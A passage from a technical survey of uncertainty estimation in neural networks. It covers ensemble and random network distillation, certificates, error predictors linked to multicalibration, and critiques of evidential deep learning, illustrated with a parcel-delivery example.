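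Malinin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and used mutual information to separate familiar test images from photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.88 and the student 0.84. Adding CIFAR-10 images to the student's training set raised its score to 0.87. A student trained only on the average prediction does not provide mutual information, so its total uncertainty was used instead. It scored 0.74, slightly below a single ordinary network.

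These scores depend only on the ranking. When Malinin and colleagues compared the uncertainty values for CIFAR-10, the student matched the ensemble well on familiar images but gave consistently higher uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. With extra training images, the student's distribution of mutual information was closer in shape to the ensemble's but shifted upwards. The higher values don't harm the detection of unfamiliar images and may even help, but they matter to a user who wants to know how much the ensemble's members would have disagreed.

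### Predicting the variance of an ensemble that nobody trains

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) also removes the need to train the teacher. It starts from a theory of very wide networks, in which the important quantity is the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')$. This is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at $x$ and $x'$. It is large if a change of weights that moves the prediction at $x$ also moves it at $x'$.

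In the limit of infinite width, this kernel is the same for every random start and doesn't change during training. With a small correction to the starting functions, the variance of an infinite ensemble trained on inputs $X$ is then

$$V(x)=\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

This is the variance formula for a Gaussian process without noise. Calculating it directly requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, which is impractical for large datasets. But the second term is also the prediction that a wide network makes at $x$ after training on the artificial labels $\Theta(X,x)$, which measure how similar each training input is to $x$.

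In the earlier Gaussian process example, the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$ and the one training point is at distance 1 from $x$, so its artificial label is 0.61. A model with this kernel that learns the label predicts $0.61\times0.61=0.37$ at $x$. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.63, the same variance as before.

Training a new network for every $x$ would take far too much computation, so Zanger and colleagues train one network $g(x,c)$ on many pairs, where $c$ is the point whose uncertainty is being estimated. The loss is the squared difference between $g(x,c)$ and $\Theta(x,c)$. The estimated variance for a new input is $\Theta(x,x)-g(x,x)$. This is only approximate, since the network has to generalize to new values of $c$. In practice, they also calculate the kernel from the last layer alone.

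They trained classifiers on one of four sets of small images, such as digits or clothing, and tested whether the scores were higher on the other sets and on distorted images. The average AUROC was 0.966 when $c$ came from the training images, 0.982 with altered copies of them, and 0.986 with unlabelled images from the test domains. An ensemble of 15 networks reached 0.940. Because the student outperformed a real ensemble by this much, the test can't be measuring how faithfully it copies one. Part of the difference may arise because the theoretical teacher is an infinite ensemble, since going from 3 to 15 networks raised the real ensemble's score from 0.923 to 0.940.

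### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*) replaces the trained teacher with a target network $g$, whose weights are random and never trained. A second network $u$, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the inputs seen so far by minimizing $\|u(x)-g(x)\|^2$. The same squared difference at a new input is the uncertainty score. It is usually small near the training inputs and larger elsewhere.

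Burda and colleagues designed the method for exploration, partly to avoid the noisy TV problem. The target network's output for a frame of static is a fixed function of that frame, so the predictor can learn it and the agent's bonus can fall with practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that received only this bonus, without the game's points, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

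"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also reports a simpler test, in which the predictor was trained on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the lower the predictor's error in copying the target network on new images of that digit. The method depends on the predictor not learning to copy the target on every input, which would make the score zero everywhere. A perfect learner could do this by working out the target's weights, but the predictor in this test, trained with ordinary gradient descent, did not.

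Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, noise, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that doesn't find the best available function. Their choice of target removes the second and third causes from the copying task, but not from the main predictor's task. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong even where the copying error has fallen to zero.

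### When the copying error matches an ensemble's variance

Burda and colleagues suggested that the copying error measures uncertainty about a function whose labels are all zero. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, turn this idea into a theorem for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, a network that starts as the random function $f_0$ and trains to convergence on labels $y$ becomes

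$$f(x)=f_0(x)+w(x)\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$$

where $w(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ depends only on the inputs. For two ensemble members with starting functions $a_0$ and $b_0$, the labels cancel from the difference:

$$a(x)-b(x)=\big(a_0(x)-b_0(x)\big)-w(x)\big(a_0(X)-b_0(X)\big)$$

The copying error follows the same formula, with the predictor's starting function in place of $a_0$ and the random target in place of $b_0$. It therefore has the same distribution as the difference between two ensemble members. The expected square of such a difference is twice the variance, just as the squared difference between two delivery times averages twice the noise variance. Half the expected squared copying error therefore equals the ensemble's variance. (One corollary in the paper omits the factor of two, but its proof and the later theorem include it.)

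A single copying error is a poor estimate of this average, so practical versions give both networks many outputs. In the infinite limit, these outputs behave like independent networks, and half the mean squared copying error over $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ ensemble members. Four outputs are therefore equivalent to the usual ensemble of five, and the standard deviation of either variance estimate is about 71% of its mean. With 512 outputs, it falls to about 6%.

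The variance of such an ensemble is generally not that of a Bayesian posterior, because one kernel describes the networks' initial functions and another describes their training. Zanger and colleagues construct a different random target that makes the two kernels match. The error in copying this target then behaves like a random draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel, shifted to have mean zero. Adding the error to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample.

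The proofs assume infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, training to convergence in infinitely small steps, and a fixed dataset. Practical networks learn new features during training, which networks in this regime don't, and an exploring agent's dataset keeps growing. The numerical check used only 10 training points in three dimensions and two-layer networks, and the gap between copying errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks became wider. How closely the two agree in large practical networks is an open question.

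In the theorem, the labels cancel, so the score depends only on the inputs, like the variance of a Gaussian process. In the same limit, a real ensemble's disagreement also depends only on the inputs. Even the Bayesian version gives the right expected excess risk only if the kernel describes well how delivery times vary from route to route, which cannot be checked from the copying error.

### Functions that vanish on the training data

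Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, dispense with the random network and use zero as the target for every training input. They take a trained network and read off the features $\phi(x)$ that it computes just before its final prediction. They then train a set of linear functions of these features, called certificates, to return zero on all the training data. The certificates are the columns of a matrix $C$, and the loss is

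$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c\big(C^\top\phi(x_i),0\big)+\lambda\,\big\|C^\top C-I\big\|$$

Without the second term, $C=0$ would minimize the loss but give every input a score of zero. The term pushes the certificates to be *orthonormal*, meaning that each has length 1 and they are perpendicular to one another. The score of a new input is $\|C^\top\phi(x)\|^2$. The main network needs no retraining, and prediction takes only one small extra matrix multiplication.

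Suppose a network has two features that are always equal in the training data. The certificate $(\phi_1-\phi_2)/\sqrt2$ is then zero on every training example. A new input with features 3 and 1 gives a squared output of 2, which marks it as unusual. An input with features 1,000 and 1,000 gives zero, even if no training feature exceeded 5. With squared loss, linear certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least and respond only to changes in those directions. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz conclude from their theorem that certificates can detect a new distribution if its features vary in sufficiently different directions.

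The method was tested on four ten-class image datasets, each split into five familiar and five unfamiliar classes. Telling these two groups apart is harder than telling digits from clothing, because both groups come from the same dataset.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | Clothing | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Certificates without the orthonormality term | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
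| Entropy of the classifier's prediction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mutual information from dropout | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Random network distillation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The certificates did best on average, but they were only slightly better than the entropy of the classifier's own prediction, which requires nothing extra. Random network distillation averaged 0.944 in the 2025 experiments with small images, but here it was close to chance on two datasets. In this case it copied a random function of the classifier's last-layer features, and the unfamiliar images were much more like the familiar ones. Its usefulness evidently depends heavily on both factors.

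Certificates use labels only indirectly, through the features the main network has learned. If the network ignores a parcel's weight, an unprecedented weight changes neither the features nor the score. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz also assume that the model is not misspecified, reasoning that deep networks can approximate any function. Their score therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is. It will be low on a route with fifty thousand records even if the model is consistently two days off, and it may be high on a new route even if the prediction is exactly right.

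An error predictor could still use a novelty score, such as a copying error or a certificate score, as one more stationarizing feature. It would then learn from observed losses how much error to expect at each level of novelty, including any error that remains when the novelty is zero.

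## When a second model can predict a model's loss better than the model itself

A classifier that predicts probabilities already estimates its own loss. If it gives a parcel a 70% chance of arriving on time and that probability is right, the squared loss is $0.3^2=0.09$ in seven cases out of ten and $0.7^2=0.49$ in the other three, for an average of 0.21. This estimate needs no extra training or held-out data, so an error predictor is worth training only if it does better. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues prove that it can do better only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a way that the error predictor can detect. Once detected, such errors can usually be corrected.

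### The baseline and the advantage over it

The theory covers outcomes that are either 0 or 1, and $p(x)$ is the main predictor's probability that the outcome is 1. The loss must be proper, which means that predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. Squared loss and log loss are both proper. The self-entropy estimate is the expected loss if the predicted probability is true:

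$$H(p)=p\,\ell(1,p)+(1-p)\,\ell(0,p)$$

If a binary label is drawn using the model's predicted probability $p$, the expected squared loss is $p(1-p)$. The expected log loss is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which many researchers use as a score for total uncertainty.

The advantage of an error predictor $e$ is the amount by which it reduces the squared error of the loss estimate:

$$\mathrm{adv}(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-H(p))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-e)^2\big]$$

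The error predictor's potential advantage depends on what it receives. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A prediction-only error predictor receives just $p(x)$, as the self-entropy estimate does. An input-aware one also receives the input features. A representation-aware one receives a further representation of the input, which may be internal or external. Internal representations are what the main network computes on the way to its prediction, such as the hidden layers that Yoo and Kweon's module uses. A powerful enough error predictor could work out the same information from the input, so internal representations only save computation. External representations, such as a doctor's notes or the features of another network, can contain information that the input lacks.

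### Two kinds of parcel with the same prediction

Suppose half of a company's parcels are light and half are heavy, and the main predictor gives every parcel a 0.7 probability of arriving on time. The true probability is 0.9 for light parcels and 0.5 for heavy ones.

| Squared loss | Light parcels | Heavy parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
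| Self-entropy estimate | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pointwise risk | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Excess risk | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The self-entropy estimate of 0.21 is too high for light parcels and too low for heavy ones. A prediction-only error predictor receives 0.7 every time, so its best estimate is the average loss, which is also 0.21. An input-aware error predictor can use the weight to return 0.13 for light parcels and 0.29 for heavy ones. Each of these differs from 0.21 by 0.08, so the advantage is $0.08^2=0.0064$, and the squared error of the loss estimate falls from 0.0336 to 0.0272. Most of the variation in the loss remains unpredictable, because each individual loss is either 0.09 or 0.49 and the weight doesn't determine which.

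The predicted loss is more than twice as high for heavy parcels, but the excess risk is the same for both kinds, so the whole difference is noise. Someone who read the predicted loss as epistemic uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the model has much more to learn about heavy parcels. The right ranking depends on the purpose. Paplhám and colleagues consider a system that may decline to answer some inputs. To keep the average loss low, it should decline those with the highest pointwise risk, here the heavy parcels. To keep the average excess risk low, it should rank inputs by excess risk, which puts both kinds of parcel level. If there are limits on both averages, they prove that the best score is a weighted sum of the noise and the excess risk, with at least half of the weight on the excess risk.

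The average of 0.21 consists of 0.17 from noise and 0.04 from excess risk. A calibrated classifier's self-entropy estimate therefore already includes its average excess risk. But the estimate doesn't show how the loss differs among inputs that receive the same prediction.

### Why an advantage implies miscalibration

The main predictor in the example is calibrated, because 70% of the parcels given a probability of 0.7 arrive on time, but it isn't calibrated within each weight class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against discrimination. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group that a given class of test functions can pick out. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a predictor is calibrated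 for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are too few to affect the overall figures much, but nobody should use the predictor to make decisions about them.

A test function $c$ gives each input a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest correlation between any of these weightings and the main predictor's errors:

$$\mathrm{MCE}(C,p)=\max_{c\in C}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p(X))\,c(X)\big]\Big|$$

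With a weight of 1 for light parcels and −1 for heavy ones, the errors of 0.2 and −0.2 no longer cancel, and their weighted average is 0.2. If the test functions could depend only on the prediction, the average would be zero. The failures that can give an error predictor an advantage therefore depend on what it has access to. If it has only the prediction, any advantage must come from ordinary miscalibration. If it also has the input, the advantage must come from a failure of multicalibration. If it also has the model's representation, the advantage must come from a failure that a test function can detect using that representation.

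The proof rests on an identity that holds for every proper loss:

$$\ell(y,p)=H(p)+(y-p)\,H'(p)$$

Here $H'$ is the slope of $H$. The outcome $y$ is either 0 or 1, so a straight line in $y$ passes through both losses, $\ell(0,p)$ and $\ell(1,p)$. The line's height at $y=p$ is the self-entropy estimate, and for a proper loss the line's slope is $H'(p)$. For squared loss, $H'(p)=1-2p$, which is −0.4 at a prediction of 0.7. This equals the loss for a parcel that arrives on time (0.09) minus the loss for a late one (0.49).

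The self-entropy estimate therefore misses $(y-p)H'(p)$. With $p^*$ for the true probability, the average of this term at one input is

$$R-H(p)=(p^*-p)\,H'(p)$$

For light parcels this is $0.2\times(-0.4)=-0.08$, which is the gap between 0.13 and 0.21.

Now let $\delta=e-H(p)$ be the correction that the error predictor makes to the self-entropy estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

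$$\mathrm{adv}(e)=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,H'(p)\,(Y-p)\big]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so the expectation in the first term must be at least half of the advantage. That expectation is the correlation between the main predictor's errors and the test function $\delta H'(p)$. Any error predictor with a positive advantage therefore gives a test function that shows a failure of multicalibration.

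The proof of the converse constructs an error predictor. Suppose a function $\delta$ with values between −1 and 1 satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\delta H'(p)(Y-p)]=\beta$ for some $\beta>0$. Adding $\beta\delta$ to the self-entropy estimate then gives an advantage of at least $2\beta^2-\beta^2=\beta^2$. In the example, if $\delta$ is −1 for light parcels and +1 for heavy ones, then $\beta=0.08$. The error predictor returns $0.21-0.08=0.13$ for light parcels and $0.21+0.08=0.29$ for heavy ones, which are the true risks.

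Put together, for losses between 0 and 1, the theorem is

$$\tfrac12\max_{e\in F}\mathrm{adv}(e)\;\le\;\mathrm{MCE}(C,p)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{e\in F'}\mathrm{adv}(e)}$$

where $F$ is the class of error predictors, $C$ contains the test function $(e-H(p))H'(p)$ for each of them, and $F'$ extends $F$ with mixtures of its members and the self-entropy estimate. The two bounds can be far apart. An advantage of 0.0064 guarantees a multicalibration error of at least 0.0032, but a multicalibration error of 0.0032 guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001. In practice a real failure of multicalibration may thus give an advantage too small to measure.

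### Predictions where the loss reveals nothing

Suppose the main predictor gives every parcel a probability of 0.5. The squared loss is then 0.25 whether or not the parcel arrives on time, so the self-entropy estimate equals the loss exactly and no error predictor can do better. This holds even if the true probability is 0.9 for some parcels and 0.1 for the others, which makes the excess risk 0.16 for every parcel. Gollakota and colleagues call such a prediction a blind spot. It occurs where $H'(p)=0$, because both outcomes then give the same loss. For squared loss and log loss, the only blind spot is at 0.5.

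Predictions near the blind spot are affected too. If the main predictor gives 0.55 to two equal groups with true probabilities of 0.75 and 0.35, it is off by 0.2 in each, as in the parcel example. But $H'(0.55)$ is only −0.1, so the largest possible advantage is 0.0004, a sixteenth of what it was at 0.7. An error predictor for a yes-or-no classifier is therefore least informative about excess risk where the classifier's predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

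To get around this, Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses with different blind spots. For example, adding 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the parcel arrives on time moves the blind spot from a prediction of 0.5 to 0.7. The added amount doesn't depend on the prediction, so the loss remains proper and the excess risk stays the same. At a prediction of 0.5, the loss is now 0.65 for an on-time parcel and 0.25 for a late one, so an error predictor can learn which parcels tend to be late, which more or less makes it a second classifier for the original outcome.

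### Experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, one on credit default and one on responses to a bank's marketing. They trained six kinds of main predictor (naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks with three hidden layers). For each, they trained four kinds of error predictor (a decision tree, boosted trees, support vector regression and a neural network) to predict the squared loss from the input features and the main predictor's output. They measured calibration in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, and took the worst subgroup's calibration error as the multicalibration error.

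The error predictor's advantage was larger when the main predictor had a higher multicalibration error, and this held for every kind of error predictor tested. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible in every subgroup, so on these datasets an error predictor was of little use for the models a practitioner would be most likely to choose.

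The experiments agree with the theorem but test it only loosely. They measure calibration error in a few subgroups chosen in advance, whereas the quantity in the theorem depends on the class of error predictors. A main predictor may also still have much left to learn when the advantage is negligible, because that result shows only that these error predictors, with these features and this amount of data, did not predict its loss noticeably better than it did itself.

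Image classifiers left more room for improvement. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trained small error predictors on held-out images to predict a network's mistakes from its internal features. They measured how the predictors' advantage over a baseline, one minus the network's highest class probability, changed after the first pass through the training data. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs in 196 classes, it grew considerably for ordinary networks. It also grew after temperature scaling, which corrects general overconfidence by dividing a network's raw scores by a constant, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. For deep ensembles of five networks, the change stayed near zero on all three datasets, though the predictors could still have had a large advantage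 throughout training.

Rabanser and Papernot also connect the advantage to the accuracy a system loses by choosing the wrong inputs to answer. Let $c$ be the share of inputs it answers and $A$ the largest available advantage. They state that this loss is at most $\sqrt{2A}$ for every $c$, but their proof drops a division by $c$. Suppose a classifier is certain but always wrong on 1% of inputs, almost certain and always right on another 1%, and has exact self-estimates on the rest. Then $A$ is about 0.01 and the stated bound is 0.14. Yet if the system answers only the 1% of inputs with the highest confidence, every answer is wrong, while a perfect ranking would make every answer right. A bound of $\sqrt{2A/c}$ does hold for the best possible error predictor, so a small advantage limits the loss for systems that answer most inputs but may not for those that answer few.

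### A useful error predictor exposes a repairable fault

In the parcel example, the error predictor's output is enough to correct the main predictor. Solving the equation for $R-H(p)$ gives

$$p^*=p+\frac{R-H(p)}{H'(p)}$$

The corrected prediction is $0.7+(-0.08)/(-0.4)=0.9$ when the predicted loss is 0.13, and 0.5 when it is 0.29. These corrections lower the average squared loss from 0.21 to 0.17. They also make the error predictor redundant, because the new self-entropy estimates of 0.09 and 0.25 are exactly right.

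For squared loss, the possible improvement is at least as large as the advantage. The best correction to the self-entropy estimate is $(p^*-p)(1-2p)$, and its square can't exceed $(p^*-p)^2$, the excess risk. If the error predictor can't distinguish certain inputs, the same bound holds with $p^*$ replaced by their average outcome. In the example, the advantage is 0.0064 and the improvement is 0.04.

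This creates a dilemma for networks with one output for the prediction and another for its loss. At the end of training, either the loss output is hardly better than the self-entropy estimate, which can be computed from the prediction itself, or it reveals a fault in the prediction output. Gollakota and colleagues add that the loss output may still be useful during training. They compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The discriminator guides the generator during training, but ideally it can no longer distinguish the images by the end.

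Another benefit of repairing the main predictor is that correct probabilities give a self-entropy estimate for any loss, whereas an error predictor learns only one. Gollakota and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a single predictor whose self-entropy estimates are nearly as good as those of the best error predictor in a given class, for all of the infinitely many proper losses whose value changes no faster than the prediction does.

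How often the dilemma arises depends on how many such faults ordinary training leaves behind. We might expect few in large networks, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that correcting a failure of multicalibration always lowers the squared loss, so a network that could include the correction would have a lower loss with it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. In the experiments of *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), ordinary training left almost nothing to correct on one dataset, but on the others the uncorrected model had a higher multicalibration error than the corrected ones. These results and those on car photographs suggest that faults are common enough to look for, especially in tasks with many classes and few examples of each.

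Multicalibration violations can be hard to find. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies a common version of multicalibration error that adds up the miscalibration at each predicted value. Learning a predictor with error at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ labelled examples, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. For some classes of groups, even approximating the error of an existing predictor is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. For these classes, it is easier to learn a multicalibrated predictor than to measure how far a given one is from being multicalibrated. The difficulty of measuring the error disappears in a stricter version that allows a different group for each predicted value. An error predictor that receives the main predictor's output can also pick out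 different groups at different predicted values, which may be one reason ordinary regression works as a check.

### When a second model is still useful

The dilemma assumes that both models have the same information and that someone can change the main predictor. If the parcel company's main predictor doesn't receive the weight, its best possible prediction is 0.7, and its excess risk given its own inputs is zero. An error predictor that receives the weight still has an advantage of 0.0064. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that screens X-rays with a network trained elsewhere. The hospital can't train its own, but it has its patients' medical histories, which the network never received. An error predictor could use those histories to decide which scans a doctor should check.

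*COVER* (2026) measures the value of such extra information for a model that assigns sections of a sleep recording to sleep stages. Every method accepted the same number of predictions for each person. Selecting predictions by the model's own confidence let through 1,467 errors. A scorer that learned from the model's errors, using only that model's outputs, let through 1,198, and one that also received the outputs of a second sleep-staging model let through 867. Disagreement between the two models was a poor score by itself and let through 2,284. Combining the two models' probabilities without learning from errors let through 1,031, so the second model's outputs helped even without such learning, but less than with it.

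Fresh labels are another source of information, because they reveal errors that the main predictor's training data didn't. But they could instead be used to train the main predictor. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that Hansen and colleagues found that, on some benchmark tasks, models trained for ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models for which part of the data was set aside for a separate correction. Holding out labels for an error predictor is thus easiest to justify when the main predictor is already finished, or when the error predictor's estimates will be used to choose which labels to buy next.

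The data may also change after training. Suppose the share of heavy parcels grows from half to four fifths, so that only 58% of all parcels arrive on time. The constant prediction of 0.7 is then no longer calibrated, and the average squared loss rises to 0.258 while the self-entropy estimate stays at 0.21. Even a prediction-only error predictor can learn the higher loss from new labels. An input-aware one that learned losses of 0.13 for light parcels and 0.29 for heavy ones from the old data needs no update, because the expected loss within each weight class has not changed. If heavy parcels began to arrive late more often, it would be as outdated as the main predictor. Rabanser and Papernot found that the more severely they distorted images, the further classifiers fell short of an ideal ranking of their own mistakes.

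Some main predictors can't be retrained because another company owns them or an institution has adopted them as a standard. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) looks for local errors in such finished models. One is APACHE IVa, a formula that predicts deaths in intensive care. Earlier studies had found that it predicts too many, and the audit located this excess in two of the three patient groups large enough to test. The audit formed its groups from patterns in the outcomes, but groups learned from the model's own errors did better in some cases, such as when the errors depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome. For example, a model might wrongly predict delays for red parcels. Colour has no effect on the actual delays, so only a method that learns from the errors will find the problem.

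Even when nobody can retrain a model, its predictions can sometimes be corrected. The parcel company can replace the model's output of 0.7 with 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the parcel's weight. The second model is then more useful for correcting predictions than for warning about them. A warning is better if the company has to report the original prediction, or if it can send doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model.

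Finally, many models give no estimate of their own loss. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, has a separate module that predicts how well each outline overlaps with the true one, because an outline doesn't indicate its own accuracy. A regression model that predicts only a number of days also gives no estimate of its loss. If it predicts the true mean for two routes with noise variances of 1 and 9, an error predictor can learn that errors are larger on the second route, even though the predictions can't be improved. An error predictor has no such advantage in yes-or-no classification when the model predicts the true probability, because that probability also determines the noise.

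In regression, an error predictor can also detect a lack of knowledge that neither model can repair. Suppose the main predictor gives 5 days for every new route, the true mean is 3 days on half of these routes and 7 on the other half, and the noise variance is 4. If the available features don't show which routes are fast, 5 days is the best prediction. The squared loss averages 8, and an error predictor can learn this from the fact that the routes are new. It learns the size of the errors but not their direction, so it can't correct the prediction. If the main predictor also outputs a variance, it can learn the same 8, and the error predictor then has no advantage.

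## Whether a loss function can make a network report its own ignorance

A network can learn to predict its total expected loss as a second output. Evidential deep learning is meant to also separate lack of knowledge from noise, using a single network trained on ordinary labels. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) defines it as a family of approaches in which a network can fall back on a uniform prior for unknown inputs.

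### Evidence as a count

For classification, these networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, like the student in ensemble distribution distillation, but they are trained without an ensemble. The parameters work like counts. Suppose a company wants to estimate the probability that a parcel on a route arrives on time. It starts with a parameter of 1 for "on time" and 1 for "late", which makes every probability equally plausible. Bayesian updating then adds 1 to the matching parameter for each parcel observed.

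| Parcels observed | Parameters | Predicted probability of "on time" | Evidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 3 on time, 1 late | 4, 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 50 on time, 50 late | 51, 51 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 35,000 on time, 15,000 late | 35,001, 15,001 | 0.70 | 50,000 | 0.002 |

The first and third rows give the same prediction, but the evidence shows that the first comes from ignorance and the third from a route that really is unpredictable.

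An evidential network has to produce such counts for inputs it has never seen. Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in 2018, also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, with a flat distribution as the target. Most later methods use only the ordinary training set. If $Q$ is the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs for an input with label $y$, a typical loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[\ell(y,p)\big]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,U)$$

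The first term is the average loss of label probabilities $p$ drawn from $Q$. The second penalizes $Q$ for moving away from the uniform distribution $U$, with a weight $\lambda$ that the user chooses.

### Too much confidence or too little

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) ask whether the distribution that minimizes such a loss expresses what the learner knows. They study a single input whose outcome is observed repeatedly, like a coin toss. They require that the uncertainty never rises on average as tosses accumulate, and that it falls at some point. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the distribution must shrink to a single point at the true probability.

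Their first theorem covers the loss without a penalty. It assumes that the loss of an average prediction is never above the average loss of the individual predictions, which is true of squared loss and log loss. The minimizer is then a single point at every sample size. For squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome, the reason is visible in the formula

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[(y-p)^2\big]=(y-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

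where $m$ is the mean of $Q$. The parameters (7, 3) and (70, 30) both predict 0.7, but the variance is 0.019 for the first and 0.002 for the second. The second therefore has the lower loss whatever the label, even if the company has seen only four parcels.

The other two theorems add the penalty. Theorem 2 assumes that the loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimizes the expected loss, and that the expected loss changes at a limited rate near the truth. Under these assumptions, some spread remains even with unlimited data if $\lambda$ is above a certain threshold. Theorem 3 assumes that any spread in $Q$ raises the average loss by a positive amount. In that case, the minimizer is again a single point at every sample size if $\lambda$ is below another threshold.

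Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, when it is $-\infty$. The penalty on a single point is therefore infinite for any positive $\lambda$, so Theorem 3 is false. For the usual losses, the conclusion of Theorem 2 holds for every positive $\lambda$, not only large ones.

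For log loss, Shen and colleagues derive the exact minimizer, assuming unlimited data, a flexible enough model and training that reaches the minimum. The parameter for label $k$ is

$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{q_k}{\lambda}$$

where $q_k$ is the true probability of that label. The $q_k$ sum to 1, so the total evidence is always $1/\lambda$. The same algebra works for a finite sample if the network can fit each route separately, with $q_k$ as the observed share. At $\lambda=0.1$, the evidence is 10 for a route with four records and 10 for a route with fifty thousand.

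This happens because the loss applies the penalty once per record, so the penalty grows as fast as the data, whereas Bayesian updating applies the prior only once. With a single input and $N$ records, setting $\lambda=1/N$ would give exactly the Bayesian counts, but no single value of $\lambda$ suits both routes. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering $\lambda$ as the sample grows, but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty.

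Their simulation does show uncertainty falling with more data. For a fair coin, squared loss and $\lambda=1$, the entropy of the minimizer fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for the uniform distribution. These figures match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, so they don't test the loss in the theorems. Shen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. When they trained evidential networks on more real data, test accuracy rose while the mutual information stayed almost constant. The networks' estimate of the noise also changed with $\lambda$, although noise is a property of the data.

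### Why a better loss would not help

These results leave open whether some other loss might work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) take up this question in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the label probabilities is the distribution $Q$, and the forecaster reports a distribution $R$, which may differ from it. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss of the report is

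$$S(R,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[L(R,y)\big]$$

They call $S$ a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if no report is better than the honest report $R=Q$, and strictly proper if every other report is worse.

Bengs and colleagues show that, for classification, no loss gives a proper rule if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss on a label than another exactly when it gives that label a higher average probability. The second is that some report has a lower loss on a label than a competing report despite giving it a lower average probability, and the total amount by which its losses on the other labels exceed its loss on this one is no larger than the same total for the competing report. With two labels, the second condition means that one report has a lower loss than the other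 whichever label occurs, so a learner minimizing its loss would never give the worse report, even if it matched the learner's belief. A heavy penalty on concentrated distributions can have this effect. They note that the two conditions don't cover every possible loss.

The theorem for numerical outcomes has the same structure. Its first condition uses the distance between the average prediction and the outcome instead of the average probability. The second condition is that, for some outcome distribution, reporting certainty in that distribution gives a higher loss than some other report, both for almost all outcomes near the distribution's mean and on average over the remaining outcomes. Bengs and colleagues show that deep evidential regression, the pioneering method of this kind for numerical outcomes, meets the second condition.

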